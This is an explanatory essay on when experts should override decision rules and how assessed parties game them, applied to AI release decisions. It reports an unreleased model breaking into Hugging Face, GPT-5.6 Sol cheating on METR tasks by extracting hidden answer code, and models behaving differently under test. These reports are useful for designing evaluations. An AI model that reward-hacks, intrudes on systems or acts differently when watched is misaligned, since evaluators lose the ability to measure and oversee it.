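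The formula did not account for the professor's broken leg, but people were familiar with broken legs. Reviewers may not be familiar with a new ability in an AI model. Past success at improving on a rule does not establish that reviewers should depart from it in such a case, because the method Alur, Raghavan and Shah propose assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

Experts can still notice that a rule no longer applies, even if they cannot say what will happen instead. Suppose a rule puts a model's risk at 1 percent, but a reviewer finds that the model can do something the tests were not designed for and thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. The average is 5.5 percent, above the 4.8 percent limit, so the company should hold the model back while it investigates.

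However, every new model differs from earlier ones in some way. If novelty alone were enough, reviewers could overrule the rule for every release. They should have to name the test or assumption that the new feature undermines. If a model writes better poetry than its predecessor, for example, that is no reason to distrust a test of whether it can help someone make a weapon.

### Broken legs in a release decision

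The table applies Meehl's standard to some findings that might lead reviewers to depart from a rule based on test scores.

| Finding | Is it like a broken leg? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault gave the model blank files in a third of the tests | Yes, because a low score then means very little | Fix the fault and repeat the tests |
| The model broke into another company's computers during testing | Yes, if the rule counts only test scores | Hold the model back |
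| Someone has published a way past all the safeguards | Yes, if others can repeat it | Hold the model back until a fix works |
| One reviewer finds the model's answers evasive | No, because others may disagree and the meaning is unclear | Run a further test aimed at the suspicion |
| A competitor has released a similar model | No, because this is common and does not make the model safe | Follow the rule |

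The second case has already happened, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. The fourth case is the hardest. A suspicion about evasive answers is much weaker evidence than a broken leg, but a 1 in 21 chance of danger is enough to justify holding a model back, and some reviewers' suspicions may be right that often. A two-day test does much less harm than a long delay, so the company can take the suspicion seriously without letting it decide whether to release the model.

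Good reasons to release a model against the rule are much rarer. If testers used an outdated version of the safeguards, the company can repeat the tests with the current version and apply the rule again. An emergency might be an exception. Suppose attackers are already exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and the model could help repair it. If this makes a needless delay ten times as harmful, a dangerous release is only twice as bad as a needless delay, and the limit rises from 1/21 to 1/3. The emergency doesn't make the model safer, so reviewers should record that they changed the harm assigned to delay and kept the same estimate of danger.

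Once a company identifies a possible "broken leg", a fact that would justify departing from the rule, it can write that exception into the rule. It might decide, for instance, that a score does not count if more than 5 percent of the tests failed to run properly. Reviewers would then need discretion only for facts that nobody had foreseen. When one reviewer reports such a fact, the company can ask a second to examine the same evidence without hearing the first one's conclusion. If the second reviewer doesn't see it, it probably doesn't justify an exception.

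## What happens when people may override a rule

Meehl advised people to override a formula very rarely. Most people who can override a rule do it far more often, and records from courts, employers, probation offices and sales departments show how well their decisions turned out.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and some facts that the scores left out, such as whether the defendant was homeless. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a new offense before trial. They could reject the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18 percent of cases. They rejected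 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient, even if she agrees with its forecasts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York. Angelova's team estimated what detained defendants would have done if released from the records of judges who released nearly everyone. The judges' defendants were comparable because the court assigned cases almost at random.

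At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The 69 percent estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40 percent to nearly all.

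The remaining 10 percent, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. The 10 percent estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the group could be tiny. But the differences in skill between judges seem real, because those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half.

The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones, and for defendants with similar records, but they seem to have made better use of facts outside the score. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent offense while on release. Years of experience did not predict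 skill, and judges who had been police officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced contrary evidence. In a 2025 analysis of cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that seeing it did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the tool alone would have made them less accurate. A judge's overrides can therefore look good or bad depending on the quality of the tool.

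### Hiring managers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to a low-skilled service job. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The median worker left after 99 days, so retention mattered a great deal to the firms. Workers hired after a firm adopted the test stayed about 25 percent longer.

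Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone with a lower rating ahead of someone with a higher one. Suppose a manager fills two jobs from three green and two yellow applicants. If she hires one of each, she puts one yellow ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. If she hired both yellows, she would put each ahead of three greens, which would make six exceptions, the maximum. Her exception rate is therefore two out of six, or 33 percent. The average rate in the study was 22 percent.

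Among the 445 managers, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time, or about a week less for the median worker.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether these managers simply had weaker green applicants to choose from. They looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicant, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, a difference that could be due to chance. There was also no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, so the managers do not seem to have given up longer stays for higher productivity.

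The records did not include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had declined would look like an exception. The result was similar in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should have happened less often. The managers also did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Probation officers

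US federal probation officers score each person they supervise on 15 risk factors, and the total puts the person in one of four risk levels. An officer can choose a different level if a supervisor approves. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) found that officers changed the level in 9.4 percent of 58,524 assessments, and that only 2 percent of those changes lowered it.

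The table shows how many people police arrested again within a year.

| Level according to the score | Rearrest rate if the officer kept this level | Rearrest rate if the officer raised it to "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

The people whom officers judged more dangerous than their scores indicated had almost exactly the same number of arrests as others with the same scores. This suggests that the officers were not recognizing dangerous people whom the score had missed.

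*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people. Officers overrode the original risk level for 10.6 percent of them. On a measure of how well the levels ranked these overridden cases by risk, where random guessing scores 0.5, the original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' levels scored 0.56.

Most of this drop came from a policy that let officers treat people convicted of sex offenses as high risk whatever their risk score. Officers moved nearly everyone they reclassified under this policy to the top level, so the new levels hardly distinguished between these people and had a predictive score of 0.51. When officers used their own judgment, the predictive score fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. The study counted arrests for any offense, so it did not directly test whether officers were right to fear new sex offenses.

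Closer supervision may have prevented some crimes and so hidden the officers' skill. In the 2016 study, low-risk people whom officers moved to the high level had 3.1 contacts a month with the probation service, compared with 1.1 for those left at the low level. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels. This reply fails because both sets of levels cover the same people, so the overall rate had to be the same. The table is a better answer, because closer supervision would have had to cancel out the extra danger almost exactly at all three levels, which is possible but seems unlikely.

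Other studies that Cohen and colleagues review found similar results with different risk tools.

| People assessed | Share with an override | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 1,905 Canadian adults convicted of sex crimes | 35.1% | Lower |
| 24,245 Canadian adults convicted of other crimes | 15.1% | Lower |
| 204 Canadian youths with sex offenses | 74% | Lower |
| 184 Canadian youths with other offenses | 41.6% | Lower |
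| 3,646 Canadian adults on probation or released from custody | 6.5% | Lower among those with overrides |
| 11,008 youths in Ohio | 7% | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |

The first two rows come from a 2012 study by Wormith and colleagues. These results are not all independent, because the Canadian studies used two closely related tools. Even so, the poor results are hard to blame on one agency or on unusually frequent overrides.

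### Sales forecasts

Overrides did better in a 2009 study by Robert Fildes and three colleagues, which covered more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies. Software produced each forecast, and staff could then adjust it. At three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average.

Large adjustments tended to help the most, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which more often went in the wrong direction. A planner who cuts a forecast by half probably knows something important, such as the loss of a major customer, while one who raises it by 3 percent may only be reacting to last month's sales or hoping for a good quarter.

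Sales staff also have an advantage over probation officers because they see actual sales figures within weeks. They often know about planned promotions that the software does not account for. Even under these good conditions for an override, staff evidently made many adjustments that did harm.

### When people work with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. According to MIT Sloan, the review covered 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone.

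Comparing a person who uses an AI system with whichever of the two does better alone is a demanding test. Suppose the system is right 80 percent of the time, the person 70 percent, and the person using the system 77 percent. The combination is more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the system alone. Some summaries wrongly report that combinations did worse than both people alone and AI alone.

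The losses occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. A person and an AI together tended to outperform either one alone when the person was better at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person who is good at a task may also be good at noticing when the system is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most used AI systems much weaker than today's, but with stronger systems the AI is more often the better of the two.

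Evidence from real workplaces is mixed too. The child protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have made better decisions than their score would have alone, while most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm.

### Why people reject a good rule

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name *algorithm aversion* to people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants in their experiments chose whether to bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person, often themselves. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They seem to have forgiven a person's errors more easily than a model's.

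Not everyone has this aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and two colleagues found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Dietvorst and his colleagues reported in 2018 that letting people adjust a model's forecasts partly overcame their reluctance to use them. Participants predicted students' test scores and could choose to use the model's forecasts. Only about a third did so when they had to accept the forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could make limited changes. The size of the permitted change made little difference. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

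An employer could therefore allow small adjustments to win acceptance for a rule. But small adjustments were the ones that often did harm in the sales study, and a real broken-leg case needs a large one. If a rule puts an AI model's risk at 1 percent and the limit for release is 4.8 percent, a reviewer who can add only two percentage points cannot block its release. A company that limits routine adjustments also needs a separate way for reviewers to report a decisive fact.

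People also follow or reject rules because of who will get the blame. The economist Albright studied bail decisions that judges made with and without algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, perhaps because a judge could point to it if the defendant later committed a crime. In *Who decides?*, an account of bail decisions in Kentucky, McKay (2025) notes that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even though the underlying predictions stayed the same. A low override rate may therefore show that people feel the rule protects them from blame, rather than that they find it accurate.

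### Written reasons

Federal probation policy requires officers to give a detailed justification whenever they use their own judgment to override a score, but those overrides still reduced accuracy. In the 2016 study, officers cited drug or alcohol problems in 35 percent of overrides. The score already included those problems, so officers may have counted them twice. Others cited electronic monitoring or unpaid fines, which can add to an officer's workload without making the person more dangerous.

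Requiring officers to give reasons may have prevented even worse overrides, but the study had no comparison group of officers who did not have to give them. The reasons did at least help the researchers see what had probably gone wrong. A form could go further by having the officer name a fact that the score does not include.

Since the 1980s, US federal judges have had to give a specific reason for a sentence outside the recommended range. In 2003 Congress required them to put the reason in writing and told appeals courts to examine such sentences more strictly. In 2005 the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* made the ranges advisory and relaxed the review on appeal, but judges still had to give written reasons.

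About 70 percent of sentences fell within the guideline range shortly before *Booker*, compared with fewer than half in recent years. Prosecutors requested many of the lower sentences. Differences between judges also grew after the decision, so requiring judges to write down a reason evidently did not keep sentences consistent without a binding range and strict review. We can learn little from this about accuracy, because nobody can check a sentence against a correct answer.

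Having to justify a judgment can improve it. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their views toward it. If they have already made up their minds, they tend to defend their decision. A reviewer should therefore write down the reason for an override before settling on it and before learning what the boss thinks.

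*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that public scrutiny did not help. Just before the vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to their usual practice afterward. Misconduct hardly changed.

### Sign-offs, caps and limits on direction

In the federal probation studies, overrides reduced accuracy even though supervisors had to approve each one. The supervisors may have stopped some bad overrides, but the studies do not report how many requests they refused. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, pretrial officers also needed a supervisor's approval to recommend an override. They recommended overrides in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favor of detention.

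Supervisors can make a bad rule harder to override. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined a tool for immigration detention that stopped recommending release in 2017. After that, officers disagreed with its detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release.

The hiring study gives some support for capping how often people can override a rule, since managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers. Hoffman and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Alex Frankel on when a cap is the best policy. But the bail judges' override rates did not predict their skill, so a cap would have restricted good judges as much as bad ones.

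Suppose two reviewers each override 18 decisions out of 100. The first is right 12 times and the second 6 times, so the first adds six correct decisions and the second loses six. If a cap of nine makes each drop half of their overrides at random, the first adds three and the second loses three, and their combined net gain is still zero. The cap helps only if people give up their weakest overrides first. It can also do serious harm if a reviewer has used up the allowance when a real broken-leg case appears.

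Limiting overrides only for people with poor records would be better, but those people are hard to identify. The bail judges handled about 610 cases each on average, yet Angelova and colleagues found most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A company can more safely use a high override rate as a reason to examine both the rule and the reviewers.

Another control is to allow overrides in only one direction, usually the cautious one. The evidence does not show that cautious overrides are more accurate. When federal officers raised someone's risk level, the original level proved right. When they lowered it, rearrest rates were closer to the new level, but there were too few of these cases to be sure. In one of the Canadian studies, officers lowered the level in 144 cases and raised it in 93, and accuracy still fell. The case for letting AI reviewers hold back a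 model against the rule, but not release one, therefore rests on a dangerous release doing more harm than wrongly holding a model back.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to work with or without written reasons, approval or a cap, so the effect of each control on accuracy is largely unknown.

### What an override log must contain

An organization can learn whether its own overrides help if it records four things about each decision. The table shows an invented entry for an AI model.

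| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule's output | Version 3 of the rule gave the model 3 points out of 10 and recommended release |
| The decision | The reviewer held the model back for two weeks |
| The reason | The model had searched for its own test files, which none of the tests covered; the reviewer saw a 30 percent chance that further testing would find a serious problem |
| The later outcome | Further testing found the behavior in 12 of 200 runs, which met the definition of a serious problem set beforehand |

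The output should include the rule's version and inputs, because a later correction to either could make a sensible override look like a mistake. The reviewer should record the decision and the reason before the outcome is known. Fixed categories make reasons easier to count, but someone should check them against the written explanations. Cohen and colleagues read the justifications for 3,121 overrides that officers had filed as discretionary and found that 45 percent actually gave a reason listed in the policy.

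The log must also include decisions that followed the rule. Finding a serious problem in 30 percent of the models that reviewers hold back is little evidence of good judgment if the same tests would find one in 30 percent of the other models too. The company should therefore run the same follow-up tests on some models that nobody wanted to hold back.

Even with a complete log, it takes a long time to learn whether overrides are improving decisions. If a reviewer is right in 13 of 20 overrides, someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 13 percent of the time. A company that releases four models a year and overrides its rule for one in five would need 25 years to collect those 20 overrides. It could learn much sooner from overrides in smaller decisions that staff make every week, such as whether to investigate a suspicious transcript.

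## Gaming by the party being assessed

Judges and hiring managers can make a good rule less accurate by overriding it. The people or companies being assessed can also make it less accurate by changing the factors it measures without changing the risk.

Suppose 50 of 100 chemical plants are dangerous. In the past, 45 of the safe plants and 10 of the dangerous ones scored well in a safety inspection, so a plant with a good score had an 18 percent chance of being dangerous. The regulator then decides to license only plants with good scores. The owners of 25 dangerous plants that used to score badly find out which records the inspectors read, and tidy up those records. The plants are no more dangerous than before, but 45 safe ones and 35 dangerous ones now score well. A plant with a good score now has a 44 percent chance of being dangerous, which makes the score a much worse guide to safety.

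The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, warning that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Frankel and Kartik 2019, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*). A score can stay accurate after the regulator starts using it if safe plants can raise their scores much more easily than dangerous ones. The usual version of *Goodhart's law*, that a measure is no longer good once it becomes a target, is therefore too strong.

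An owner who forges maintenance records is cheating. An owner who repairs only the valves that inspectors check is doing the equivalent of teaching to the test, which raises the score a lot but lowers the risk only a little. An owner who repairs every valve makes the real improvement that the regulator presumably wanted. The score may rise equally in all three cases, so the regulator needs other evidence, such as the number of leaks, to tell them apart.

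### A poverty score in Colombia

In the 1990s Colombia began using a score to decide which families could get subsidized health insurance. Officials asked households about their housing, schooling and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. In cities, families scoring 47 or less qualified. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that once local officials had the formula, far fewer people scored just above the cut-off than just below it.

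A 2010 draft of the study covers about 18 million people. The government gave officials the formula some time after July 1997, and the drop at 47 appeared in 1998 and then grew. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighborhoods, but all scored 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. In total, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent fell below the cut-off, compared with half of the people in a national survey that did not affect anyone's benefits.

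Checking the arithmetic would have caught little of this, because most of the recorded scores matched the recorded answers. The false information was usually in the answers. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that local politicians were behind much of the manipulation. It was smaller in places with higher newspaper circulation, where cheating may have been riskier. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

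### Banks and mortgage lenders

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. From 2007, German banks could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, if supervisors approved the models. The higher a bank estimated a borrower's probability of default to be, the more capital it needed for the loan. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that banks systematically underreported risk.

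Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so two banks might lend to the same firm when only one of the loans had moved to the new system. Both banks had to estimate the chance that the firm would default within a year. According to the 2021 working paper, the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected the bank's required capital. The banks charged similar or higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were no safer. If actual default rates had been used instead of the banks' estimates, the required capital for loans under the new system would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher.

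The banks did not significantly lower their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system, but the underestimates were worse for loans made after the reform. Staff may therefore have preferred models that understated risk, and borrowers who looked safer on paper than they were, without ever falsifying a number.

American mortgage lenders undermined a risk model without changing any of its inputs. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) made between 1997 and 2006. Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, who saw each borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, but not what a loan officer might learn by talking to the borrower. Lenders that expected to sell a loan had little reason to find out whether the borrower was about to lose his job,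 because they would not bear the loss.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. In a 2009 draft, they reported that the model predicted about 6 percent of loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9 percent did. For loans made in 2006, the default rate was 25.5 percentage points higher than predicted. Refitting the model with newer loans cut that error to 15.1 points. About half of the original error remained when they also allowed for changes in house prices. They tested a similar model on loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans, and its average error was close to zero.

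Even if the credit scores were genuine, a score of 620 no longer meant that a loan officer had also looked for other problems. Mortgage models have also failed in a period when private firms packaged hardly any loans for investors, so lenders' incentives don't fully explain the failures.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests because their software detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the controls did much less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015, the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

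The regulator would have found nothing wrong by repeating the official test, however many cars it tried. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by fitting portable equipment to a few cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

### Making a rule harder to game

A regulator who expects gaming can give less weight to measures that are easy to change. Frankel and Kartik analyzed this in a model where each applicant has a true quality and a separate ability to inflate its score. Applicants inflate their scores more when the score counts for more. If everyone inflated by the same amount, the regulator could subtract it, so the damage comes from differences in how well applicants can inflate their scores.

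Let *w* be the weight that the regulator gives to the score. If true quality has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the ability to game, the model implies a mean squared error of

(1 − *w*)² + *k* · *w*⁴

where *k* reflects how much applicants differ in that ability. The first part is the error from paying too little attention to real differences, and the second is the error from gaming. In an example that Frankel and Kartik give, the regulator starts with a weight of 1, settles at 0.7 after repeatedly refitting the rule, and would do best with about 0.6. Those weights fit a *k* of about 0.87, which gives the errors in the table.

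| Weight on the score | How the regulator arrives at it | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses records from before anyone gamed the score | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | Refits the rule until it stops changing | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | Plans for gaming and commits to a lower weight | 0.27 |
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from responding to gaming at all. Lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.6 adds a smaller gain, and only if the regulator commits to keeping it there. At 0.6, applicants inflate their scores less, so the score becomes more informative and the best weight for the new data is about 0.75. A regulator who was free to raise the weight would do so, applicants would inflate their scores more, and the weight would drift back to 0.7. In this model, a fixed rule is therefore slightly more accurate than a well-informed person who always makes the best use of the evidence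 at hand.

Björkegren and colleagues tested a similar idea in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if it classified them as, for example, high earners. People could easily send more text messages but found it harder to change how many they received. The researchers estimated how hard each behavior was to change and built rules that allowed for this. Telling participants how the rule worked made ordinary algorithms 23 percent less accurate on average, but made the adjusted rules only about 8 percent less accurate.

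Another defense is to keep people uncertain about how they will be judged. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyzes a worker with two tasks who knows which one is easier. If he also knows how the employer will reward each task, he can concentrate on the easy one. Uncertainty about the rewards makes him divide his effort more evenly, but it also exposes him to more risk, which he dislikes.

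Vague criteria have another drawback when the aim is to assess danger, because two reviewers may interpret them differently. A regulator can avoid this by publishing exact criteria and keeping only the choice of test secret. If the regulator draws three of ten possible tests at random on the day, a company that has prepared for only five has a 1 in 12 chance of having prepared for all three. Unannounced tests also limit preparation, but they fail if the company can still prepare once the inspectors arrive.

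Using several measures also helps, especially if some have no consequences for the party being assessed. The German banks' interest rates did not affect their capital requirements, and they reflected risk that the official estimates missed. But more measures are not always better. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of welfare programs in which adding indicators of poverty could make decisions worse if officials were corrupt, because a longer list made it harder for anyone to check who qualified.

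### Choosing the best score

AI developers compete for places on public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could try many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

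To see how much luck could affect scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these margins are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so the gain from choosing among them is partly luck and partly real improvement.

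Singh and colleagues also found an example of teaching to the test. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training data from zero to 70 percent, their models' win rate on a set of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the models improved little on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena, so they have an interest in the result. Their main proposal, that the organizers publish every score, including those of private versions, is simple enough to judge on its merits.

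A developer wants a high score on a public ranking but may prefer a low one on a test of dangerous abilities, because a high score can require stronger safeguards or delay a release. The developer can influence the result by choosing which tests to run and how hard to try. A model that completes a task in 10 percent of attempts has a 65 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. A company that publishes the best of 27 results for a ranking could give the same model one attempt at each dangerous task and report both scores truthfully.

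A company could also test a model in March, train it further, and release it in June based on the March results. Singh and colleagues note that the Arena does not guarantee that a ranked model is the version customers can use. A rule can prevent some of these problems by specifying the tests, the number of attempts and the exact version of the model.

A low score does not prove that anyone gamed a test. Anthropic failed to use basic techniques for drawing out its models' abilities. This may have been an honest mistake, but it would have affected the scores in the same way as a deliberate choice. AI models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

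### The three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often broke the rules of the test. METR wanted to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

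| Scoring of attempts that involved cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, which is METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

None of these scoring methods is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as the same as doing the work. Leaving it out discards evidence from several of the longest and most informative tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task the model attempted.

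If a policy had required stronger safeguards for models that could handle 40-hour tasks, whether this model needed them would have depended on the scoring method. A rule could fix the method in advance, and METR's usual method gives 11.3 hours. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so someone could still influence the result even if the scoring method were fixed.

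METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had provided. METR was sensible to set the unreliable measurement aside, but doing so made its conclusion depend more on evidence from the company it was assessing.

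OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### Gaming people's judgment

People who use discretion can also be gamed. Before Colombian officials had the poverty formula, many families believed that an interview was enough to qualify them for benefits. Local politicians could choose when to hold the interviews, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the 1997 elections. This used a public program to win votes, though it was not necessarily corrupt. After the formula came out, politicians switched from timing the interviews to changing the answers.

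The German banks' estimates were also worse when the banks had more freedom. Under one version of the new system, a bank estimated only the probability of default, and regulators supplied the other figures. Under a more advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The gap between required capital and actual losses was larger under the advanced version.

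A company can influence reviewers without giving them false information. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the doctors saw survival rates, such as a 90 percent chance of surviving the first month after surgery, 84 percent chose surgery. When they saw the same figures as death rates, only half did. An AI developer could report that its safeguards stopped 99 percent of attacks, or that 100 of 10,000 attacks succeeded. A reviewer might react differently to the two statements, even though a rule with a cut-off of 1 percent would give the same result for both.

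Selective evidence can mislead even a careful reader. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 trials. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies and researchers had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as if they were positive. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials looked favorable, while the agency considered only about half of all 74 positive. A doctor who read every published trial, however skilled at weighing evidence, would not have learned from them about the 23 that were unpublished.

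Pressure can lead assessors to misreport what they know to be true. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors systematically gave readings just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. In a randomized experiment, some plants instead got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made several changes at once, it cannot show which mattered most.

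The researchers proved the Gujarat auditors wrong by measuring the same chimneys again, but no one can remeasure a reviewer's overall impression. If a company persuades a reviewer that a model's risk is 1 percent rather than 6 percent, the only record may be a well-argued opinion. Gaming a mechanical rule leaves better evidence, such as thousands of identical scores or a cluster of cases just under the cut-off.

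The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how much easier it is to game rules than people. Researchers find gamed rules partly because they know where to look. They found the missing drug trials only because a regulator had kept a complete list, and most holistic judgments have no such record.

Discretion does have one advantage, since a person can recognize a trick that the rule's author did not foresee. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, whereas a program that only counted correct answers would have given it full marks. But reviewers need to see the raw results to do this, because a summary from the company may leave out the evidence of a trick.

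A company could help its reviewers by registering every planned test before running any, along with the number of attempts and the model version. Reviewers could then ask about missing results, as Turner and colleagues could with the drug trials. The register would also make a mechanical rule harder to game. The register would not reveal a dangerous ability that the company never planned to test for.

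## Structured methods for expert judgment

A company that distrusts its reviewers' overall impressions of an AI model, but lacks the data to fit a rule, can change how it asks for their views. It might have them answer separately, test them on questions with known answers, or have them rate each danger before they reach a conclusion. Researchers call such methods *structured expert judgment*. The methods fix how experts are questioned or scored, or how their answers are combined, but the experts still make the estimates.

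### Averaging separate estimates

The simplest method is to have several people judge the same case separately and take the average, which made Goldberg's 29 psychologists more accurate. The gain depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose each assessor's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two assessors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of *n* assessors then has a variance of

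σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The table applies this to assessors whose errors each have a variance of 8.

| Correlation between errors | One assessor | Four assessors | Twenty assessors | No limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

When assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of twenty assessors' judgments is slightly less accurate than the average of two whose errors are independent. Averaging also does not reduce any bias they share, however many assessors there are.

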